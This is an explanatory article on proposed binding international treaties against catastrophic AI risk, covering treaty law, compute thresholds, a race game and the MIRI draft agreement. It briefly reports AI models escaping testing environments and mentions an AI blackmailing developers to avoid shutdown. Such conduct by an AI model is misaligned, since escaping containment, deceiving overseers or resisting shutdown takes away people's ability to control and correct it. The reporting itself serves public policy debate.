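# Binding International Charters for Catastrophic AI Risk and the Dispute over Europe's Regulatory Burden

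## Catastrophic AI risk, treaties and European law

Under a binding international charter on catastrophic AI risk, states would accept legal duties to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a disaster. Governments, lawyers and researchers have proposed several versions. No treaty in force in December 2026 deals specifically with catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. The nearest candidate is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gives no date for its entry into force.

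The European Union already has a detailed AI law, the AI Act of 2024, and many people there argue for fewer rules because they think companies face too many. This dispute is connected to the one over a binding AI treaty because a treaty would apply to European companies mainly through European law.

### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, the collapse of critical systems such as power grids, or a lasting loss of human control. Other serious harms, such as biased hiring tools or a wave of redundancies, fall outside this definition. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set aside what they called systemic risks, meaning damage to the labour market, the environment and global equality. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to identify the most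 capable general-purpose models.

The easiest catastrophe to imagine is deliberate misuse, in which someone who wants to cause mass harm asks a model for help with work that used to require scarce expertise, such as growing a pathogen or finding an unknown flaw in the software that runs a water system. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites a warning by Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, that AI-formulated bioweapons could endanger millions of lives. It is hard to establish how much a given model helps such a person. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's caution that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He would prefer something like a randomised trial with non-experts, which takes far more work than a quiz.

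In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues an aim that its developers did not intend and acts in ways that stop people from correcting it or switching it off. This can happen without a malicious user. The abilities that would make it possible include deceiving overseers, hacking, and self-copying to other computers. Experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are, and some believe they could end in human extinction.

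By mid-September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, had both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). A testing environment is a closed-off computer system meant to contain a model's actions. A model that escapes one is still far from a model that nobody can switch off, but developers rely on this containment when they try out abilities they do not yet trust.

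The remaining route to catastrophe is conflict between states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and he called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). An AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack to officers with minutes to decide could start a war that no government wanted.

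### Frontier models and training compute

Most proposals focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, since a frontier model of 2024 is unremarkable by the end of 2026. Lawmakers need something they can measure, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points.

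For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for presuming systemic risk, and below the 10^26 FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the US government.

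Figures like these are compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. They are practical because more compute tends to bring more capability, and because governments can monitor the concentrated supply chain for specialised chips. But the link between compute and capability is only a pattern that researchers have observed, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Researchers also dispute whether to count the compute that developers spend after the main training run. A threshold therefore works best as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and it needs frequent updating. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, but governments rarely revise treaties that quickly.

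### From declaration to treaty

The title of an international text is a poor guide to its legal force. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement, governed by international law, through which states or international organisations with the power to make treaties intend to create legal rights and duties. A pledge by AI companies is not a treaty, however formally it is signed, because companies are neither states nor international organisations.

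Political declarations have the least legal force. Governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state an aspiration without taking on a duty, as they did at Rio in 1992 on the environment. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, is another example. A government that ignores such a text may face embarrassment, but it breaches no treaty obligation. Some declarations are binding, however. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights later became customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as obligatory.

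A charter is a founding document of shared rules, which may or may not be legally binding. The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty, with duties for every member state. Many AI charters are statements of principle. For example, the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in 2023, gives newsrooms ten principles and binds no government. A charter's status can also change. The EU's institutions proclaimed the Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000 as a political statement, and it gained the legal force of a treaty only in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect. An AI charter would likewise become a binding instrument, an agreement that creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it, only if states adopted it as a treaty. The word "framework" is just as ambiguous. Guterres used it when he called for a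 global arrangement on AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

A framework *convention*, on the other hand, is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed rules to later protocols, which states normally ratify separately. The standard example is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited the chemicals that damage it. Governments can start this way before they agree on numbers, and the later steps go faster because the institutions already exist. The drawback is that a state can join the framework and stay out of the protocols that contain the more demanding obligations. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Drafters can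 reduce this problem by requiring states to accept some of the protocols when they join. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, for example, requires at least two.

In the most demanding approach, negotiators write the detailed duties into a single treaty from the start. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban, a duty to declare existing stocks and a system of inspections. Negotiators took more than a decade to settle all of this before any government could sign.

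### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of a treaty's delays, and most of the ways a state can get out of it, come from its procedure. Negotiators first agree on a text and then adopt it. Adopting it at an international conference requires the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule.

The treaty then opens for signature. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a government that signs usually takes on no positive duty under the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed a cap on training runs and then rushed to finish an enormous run before ratifying would arguably breach this obligation.

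Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. People also use the word for domestic approval, such as the consent a US president needs from two-thirds of the senators voting. That approval has no international effect until the government deposits a signed document with the treaty's official keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. Treaties generally set no deadline for ratification, so decades can pass after a state signs. A state that did not sign can usually accede instead, which has the same legal effect in one step.

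Even after states ratify a treaty, it takes effect only when it meets the conditions for entry into force set out in its text. The 1967 refugee protocol needed only six accessions. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications; it opened in 1998 and took effect in 2002, without the United States, China or Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, several of which have held out, and it is still not in force thirty years later. The leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China, so a treaty that required few ratifications could start quickly, but perhaps without either country, while requiring both to ratify would give each a veto. Drafters can reduce this problem by allowing provisional application, under which willing states begin to apply the treaty before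 it formally takes effect.

A treaty of this kind places duties on states, but private companies train most frontier models. Each government therefore has to pass or adapt laws, appoint an authority and set penalties before the treaty changes what a developer must do. A state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to a gap in its own law, but the treaty's practical effect still depends heavily on how seriously each country implements it.

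A state may also join a treaty with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change the effect of certain provisions for that state. Drafters can prohibit reservations, as they did in the Rome Statute. If a treaty does not mention reservations, they must still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A party that does not object to a reservation within twelve months is considered to have accepted it.

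Amending a treaty can take nearly as long as making one, since parties normally have to ratify the amendment too. Under many treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. This process is poorly suited to a compute threshold that becomes outdated within months. Negotiators who want an adjustable threshold would have to write a faster procedure into the original text, such as one under which a change takes effect unless a party objects within a set period.

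States can also withdraw from a treaty. Many treaties have a clause that allows this after a notice period, which can be as short as three months. If a treaty has no such clause, a state must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The remaining parties stay bound even if their number falls below the minimum needed to bring the treaty into force.

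### How an EU regulation differs

An EU regulation does not require most of these steps. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, adopt it together. The Council normally needs the votes of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the Union's population. A government may therefore have to apply a regulation it voted against.

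Once in force, an EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states. National parliaments do not ratify it, and governments cannot attach reservations. Companies and citizens can rely on it in national courts, and judges must set aside any national law that conflicts with it. A directive is closer to a treaty, because it sets a result and leaves each state to write the law that achieves it.

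The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after publication, although its duties begin in stages. Although it is a regulation, member states still have to appoint supervisors and set penalties. The Act is easier to update than most treaties because the Commission's AI Office is responsible for revising the compute threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and no new round of ratification is needed. A member state cannot withdraw from the Act while staying in the Union, so it must either leave or persuade the others to change the Act.

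### Regulatory burden

Those same features explain why businesses fight so hard over what goes into an EU regulation. Regulatory burden means the money, time and lost opportunities that rules impose on those who must follow them. It doesn't count a rule's benefits, so a heavy burden may be justified if the rule prevents enough harm.

Part of the regulatory burden is the direct cost of compliance, which includes lawyers, documentation, testing and outside audits. Researchers can calculate this from invoices and working hours if they subtract the cost of work the company would have done anyway. If a developer already tests its models for security flaws, a law requiring the same tests adds little cost beyond the paperwork to prove they were done.

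Delay can cost more than compliance. Suppose a company spends €200,000 on compliance and launches a product six months late, and the product would have earned €100,000 a month. The delay costs up to €600,000, and less if customers wait and buy later. Unclear rules can cause delay even when they turn out to be mild, because companies postpone launches until regulators publish guidance.

Projects that never start are the hardest part of the regulatory burden to measure. When a founder drops an idea or opens the company in another country, there is no compliance bill to count. To estimate these losses, researchers must compare investment or product launches with those in a similar place or period without the rule, then exclude other causes such as scarce capital or expensive energy. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison they choose, so the two sides can disagree about whether the loss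 is enormous or exists at all.

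## Why some hold that a binding international charter is needed

A national AI law burdens the companies it can reach but does little about a dangerous model that a developer builds and keeps in another country. Supporters of a binding charter point to this gap and argue that harm from advanced AI would cross borders, that no country controls the technology alone, and that companies can move away from strict rules. They also argue that governments neglect safety for fear of falling behind a rival.

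### Harm that crosses borders

An engineered virus would spread by air travel, and malicious code over the internet, whatever the law where the developer works. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The same internet connection leads to servers in every other country.

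Governments tend to do too little to prevent costs that fall on other countries, which economists call externalities. Suppose a safety test costs €1 billion and prevents an expected €10 billion of harm worldwide. A country that would suffer 5% of that harm saves only €500 million, so its government has no selfish reason to require the test, although the world would be €9 billion better off. The argument is weaker for a very large country. If the United States would suffer a quarter of the harm, the test would save it €2.5 billion, so requiring the test would be in its interest whatever other countries did.

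Customary international law already requires governments to take reasonable care to stop activities on their territory from causing serious harm abroad. A contribution to Just Security, an American legal forum, argues more broadly that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new technology, and notes that the law on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. Supporters of a charter can accept this and still want one, because "reasonable care" doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or when to stop a training run, and courts usually apply the standard after the damage is done.

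### Rival developers and lenient jurisdictions

If either the United States or China banned a dangerous kind of training, developers in the other country could carry on. The country that imposed the ban would have given up a valuable technology without removing the danger. On 21 September 2026, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior officials founded by Nelson Mandela, argued in a set of AI principles that no country can manage the risks of AI on its own.

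The small number of leading countries also makes an agreement easier, since two governments could cover most frontier development. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wants a wider group of countries to take part. In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, he asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid. The supply chains include the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that manufacturers need to produce the most advanced chips. Members of a charter could refuse to sell such equipment to a state that stayed outside.

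Companies can also move, or threaten to move, to a country with weaker rules. Shipowners have done this for decades by registering vessels in places such as Panama and Liberia. Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, which summarises a campaign for binding limits, gives this as a main reason for a treaty, which would harmonise the rules so that companies gained nothing by moving.

However, moving a frontier AI developer to another country is harder than re-registering a ship. The developer needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity, scarce researchers and chips whose export the United States restricts. Governments can also regulate a foreign company by setting conditions for access to their market, as the EU does. The argument for a binding charter is therefore strongest for models that a company trains abroad and uses only internally, because these conditions give other governments little influence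 over them. A company may also win weaker rules just by threatening to leave.

### The race between states

Supporters' most important argument for a treaty is based on rivalry between governments, and a simple game illustrates it. Two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain frontier AI development until safety research catches up or to race. The invented scores below show how much each government likes each outcome, with A's score first.

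| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If B restrains, A scores 3 by restraining and 5 by racing, because racing gives it a military and economic lead. If B races, A scores 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if they had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A voluntary promise to restrain doesn't solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

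This result depends on how much a government values being the only one to race. Suppose leaders believe a rushed system could escape their control, so they lower the value of a lead from 5 to 2. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement the other is keeping. But racing is still the best reply to racing, since 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. The two governments then mainly need reassurance about each other, and shared evidence of the danger may help as much as the threat of punishment. The Next Web argued in September that the case for red lines, once based on extrapolation, is now based partly on reports of actual incidents.

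If governments do value the lead highly, a treaty has to make cheating less attractive. Let L be the value of an undetected lead and q the probability that inspectors catch a cheating state early. Once they catch it, the other state resumes racing, so the cheat scores 1 instead of L. It also pays a penalty F, such as lost trade or lost access to chips. Its expected score from cheating is:

L × (1 − q) + (1 − F) × q

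Mutual restraint is stable when this is less than 3, so q must be greater than (L − 3) / (L − 1 + F). The table gives the result for different values.

| Value of an undetected lead (L) | Detection needed with no penalty | Detection needed with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% |
| 21 | 90% | 75% |

Moderately good inspections could therefore sustain an agreement if the lead is worth 5. If governments believe that the first country to build a superhuman AI will permanently dominate the others, the lead is worth far more, and inspectors must catch nearly every violation. They must also catch violations quickly, because a state that keeps its lead after being caught loses only the penalty. Without a penalty, even perfect detection would not deter such a state.

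Inspections also do not help a state that restrains itself while its rival stays outside the treaty; the restrained state still scores 0. Drafters can protect that state by having the main duties take effect only once both powers have ratified the treaty.

Companies are in a similar position to the United States and China, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. But a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory. No authority can do this to the two states, so they would have to bind themselves.

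### Who makes the case in 2026

Many prominent people called for international action on AI in 2026, but not all asked for a treaty. On 27 March, former presidents and prime ministers joined AI researchers in signing The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The signatories warned of possible biological, chemical and nuclear catastrophes, mass surveillance, and data centres' use of electricity and water. They rejected the claims that technology moves too fast for governments, that companies will regulate themselves and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They asked governments to regulate AI and called for a more inclusive global dialogue with an essential role for the UN, but they did not ask for a treaty.

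In their September principles, The Elders were more specific about diplomacy and called on the United States and China to lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards. They wrote that international cooperation was meant to make AI safe and beneficial, not to slow progress, which separates them from campaigners who want to halt the most advanced work. They also support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject.

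Mary Robinson, a member of the group and a former president of Ireland and UN rights chief, objected after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that the commitments made there were voluntary. In a statement published by The Elders, she called for binding, globally agreed regulations. In September 2026 she wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* in TIME with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web noted that no such agreement existed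 with four months left.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and the international lawyer Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that, given technology leaders' warnings about AI, international legal efforts to regulate it are urgently needed. These efforts could include a new treaty, but international lawyers can also develop customary law, bring cases or help governments write matching national laws.

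Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay days earlier called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Global Issues. Türk welcomed the proposal in an open letter on 14 September but wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient".

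Türk sent the letter to governments and developers, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues reported that he asked the countries that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents and check their products for harm to human rights. He also wanted those governments to verify what AI systems can do. He urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition between them would not become a "race to the bottom". Governments could meet most of these requests through similar national laws. His request closest to a charter came in a speech a week earlier, when he asked for agreed red lines and independent verification. He said that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is too powerful. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring,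 but The Next Web pointed out that none of its bans limits a system's capabilities. Neither Türk nor the Human Rights Council has the power to impose such a limit.

### What earlier treaties required and achieved

The precedents that supporters usually cite have very different records. One is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear materials. In return they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, along with military alliances and the cost of building a bomb. India,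 Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the five recognised powers still have their arsenals.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. No government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped write it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining, as Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

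The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, includes inspections. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but later used chemical weapons again.

The Montreal Protocol has the best record. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members later agreed to eliminate them. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped developing countries pay for alternatives. Every UN member joined. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already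 on the list without ratifying an amendment, and negotiators could copy this procedure to adjust a compute threshold in an AI charter.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

As Blog Watch points out, governments agreed to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, so hostile powers can make agreements. But neither treaty required the superpowers to give up a technology that both considered decisive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons, and the United States had already given up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them.

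The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for the supporters. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. But both kept plenty of other nuclear weapons, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

Another difference is that governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, while companies train most frontier models. This objection is fairly weak, because private companies made CFCs and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants. Blog Watch describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would write the treaty into national law, require audits and penalise companies that broke the rules. An international body, perhaps modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would carry out standardised technical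 checks. The companies might cooperate, and the Elders note that some are asking for stronger governance of their own work, although a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a rule that delays its next model.

Software is harder to control than missiles or uranium because people can copy it. A trained model is a set of computer files, and inspectors could not prove that a country had deleted its last copy. The nearest precedent is biological weapons, which a small laboratory can hide and regrow from a tiny sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has the worst record on cheating. Supporters of limits on training argue that inspectors could intervene before there is anything to copy, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Such inspections would not help with models that developers have already released for anyone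 to download, and they will become less useful as the compute needed for training falls.

The commercial value of AI is the most serious difference. Governments gave up little economically when they banned nerve gas. CFCs were valuable, but manufacturers found substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. Uranium also has both peaceful and harmful uses, but inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. Training compute is a much cruder guide to whether a model is dangerous.

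The Elders reply that international agreements can encourage responsible development while leaving room for innovation and commercial competition. This is plausible if a charter restricts only a few extremely capable systems. It is less convincing if those systems also earn the most money or give an army the greatest advantage, because governments would then have a strong reason to cheat or stay out.

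Even some people who favour global rules doubt that governments will accept them in normal times. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) presents the argument that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The ozone treaties suggest that it would still help to start early. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention two months before British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so they already had a framework for negotiating a response.

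## Draft treaties that would stop the most advanced AI development

The strictest draft treaties would halt frontier AI development by banning training above a fixed amount of compute until researchers can show that more capable models will stay under human control. Their drafters want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at practically every mental task. They believe that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that one built anywhere would endanger everyone.

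An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning the development, possession or use of any system above 10^24 FLOP and regulating systems above 10^21. Because the ban covered use, members would have had to switch off GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. Members would have reviewed the threshold every year in Geneva. The treaty needed only two ratifications, so two countries with no frontier developers could have brought it into force, and it left inspections to an agency that members would negotiate later. Later drafts replaced these promises with detailed rules on chips, inspections and penalties.

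### What the MIRI agreement would ban

The fullest of these drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The researchers start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. But they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

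Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for this ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

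A US bill defines the systems it would ban by their traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would cover AI already in use, since the bill's sponsors themselves attribute those traits to current systems. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, while a developer can at least calculate the compute in advance.

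The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could train freely below that. Existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Inspectors can't recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

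To get permission for a training run, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, so a European start-up training a fairly small language model would need consent from both the United States and China. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

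The draft allows exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objects. Companies could also keep running their existing models.

### Registering chips and restricting research

Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many developers use to train AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Private owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move small clusters into larger, monitored data centres and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the registered chips for banned training.

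Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. The rule for chip-making machines is stricter, because a country could build its own chip industry as a member and then leave. Even a sale between two members would need the consent of both the United States and China. This rule would cover the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines, so a European government that joined would give two foreign powers a veto over one of Europe's most important exports.

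Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less compute. The draft therefore restricts research into:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training across many small sites
- more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them

Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities. Each country would set penalties for violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that used to develop frontier models.

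### Who would govern the agreement

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could admit others, but every decision would need the consent of all members. A technical body would handle the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

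The Council could also amend the treaty for all members. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they would have no vote. This would avoid slow rounds of ratification, but countries such as France or India would have to accept a treaty that two other governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if it serves their interests, and they leave the Council's eventual membership to negotiation.

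The same vetoes weaken enforcement against the two countries that matter most. An inspection of a suspicious site would need the Council's unanimous approval, so either power could block one on its own territory, as well as any finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Scher and colleagues' draft relies more on each power's intelligence services, on monitoring at registered sites and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

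### How members would respond to a violation

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

Any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could also act alone against that country, even if it had never joined. The draft calls these steps "protective actions", and they include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. They would have to use no more force than necessary, explain their actions publicly and stop once the threat was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

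The drafters argue that an explicit threat deters violations better than a vague one. They point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they don't show that such force is lawful or effective. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers reject strikes against a threat that is not imminent. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never joined it. If the suspected country had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

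*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's companion website, defends strict enforcement on the grounds that some governments may be reckless enough to go ahead despite a ban. The draft's withdrawal clause follows the same reasoning. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its registered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties.

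### When the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt could last decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would need a record of solving problems over many years. Experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and an internationally monitored project would carry out the later development. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

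The articles themselves do not contain these conditions. The limits would stay until the United States and China both agreed to relax them, so either could prolong the halt, perhaps to stop its rival from extending its lead. It is also unclear how anyone could show that a control method works on superintelligence before superintelligence exists.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be dangerous before anyone has solved it.

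### How the compute thresholds compare

Other proposals for a halt set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include compute thresholds: the MIRI draft, a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and co-authors for a "pause button" on computing power, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and co-authors, 2025), and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) argues that society can still choose to prevent human-level general AI.

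| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

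The highest compute threshold for a ban on training is a thousand times the lowest. A model trained on 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals but could get a licence under the others. Al Ramiah and co-authors would ban training at the threshold where the AI Act only adds duties. Miotti's proposed limit rose a thousandfold between his 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path*.

The speed limits would give governments time to react. A computer running at 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, while one running at 10^20 FLOP per second would need less than four months.

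To see whom each limit would affect, suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. The training time in seconds is then:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Sixteen chips together perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. The table shows the times for larger clusters and higher thresholds.

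| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

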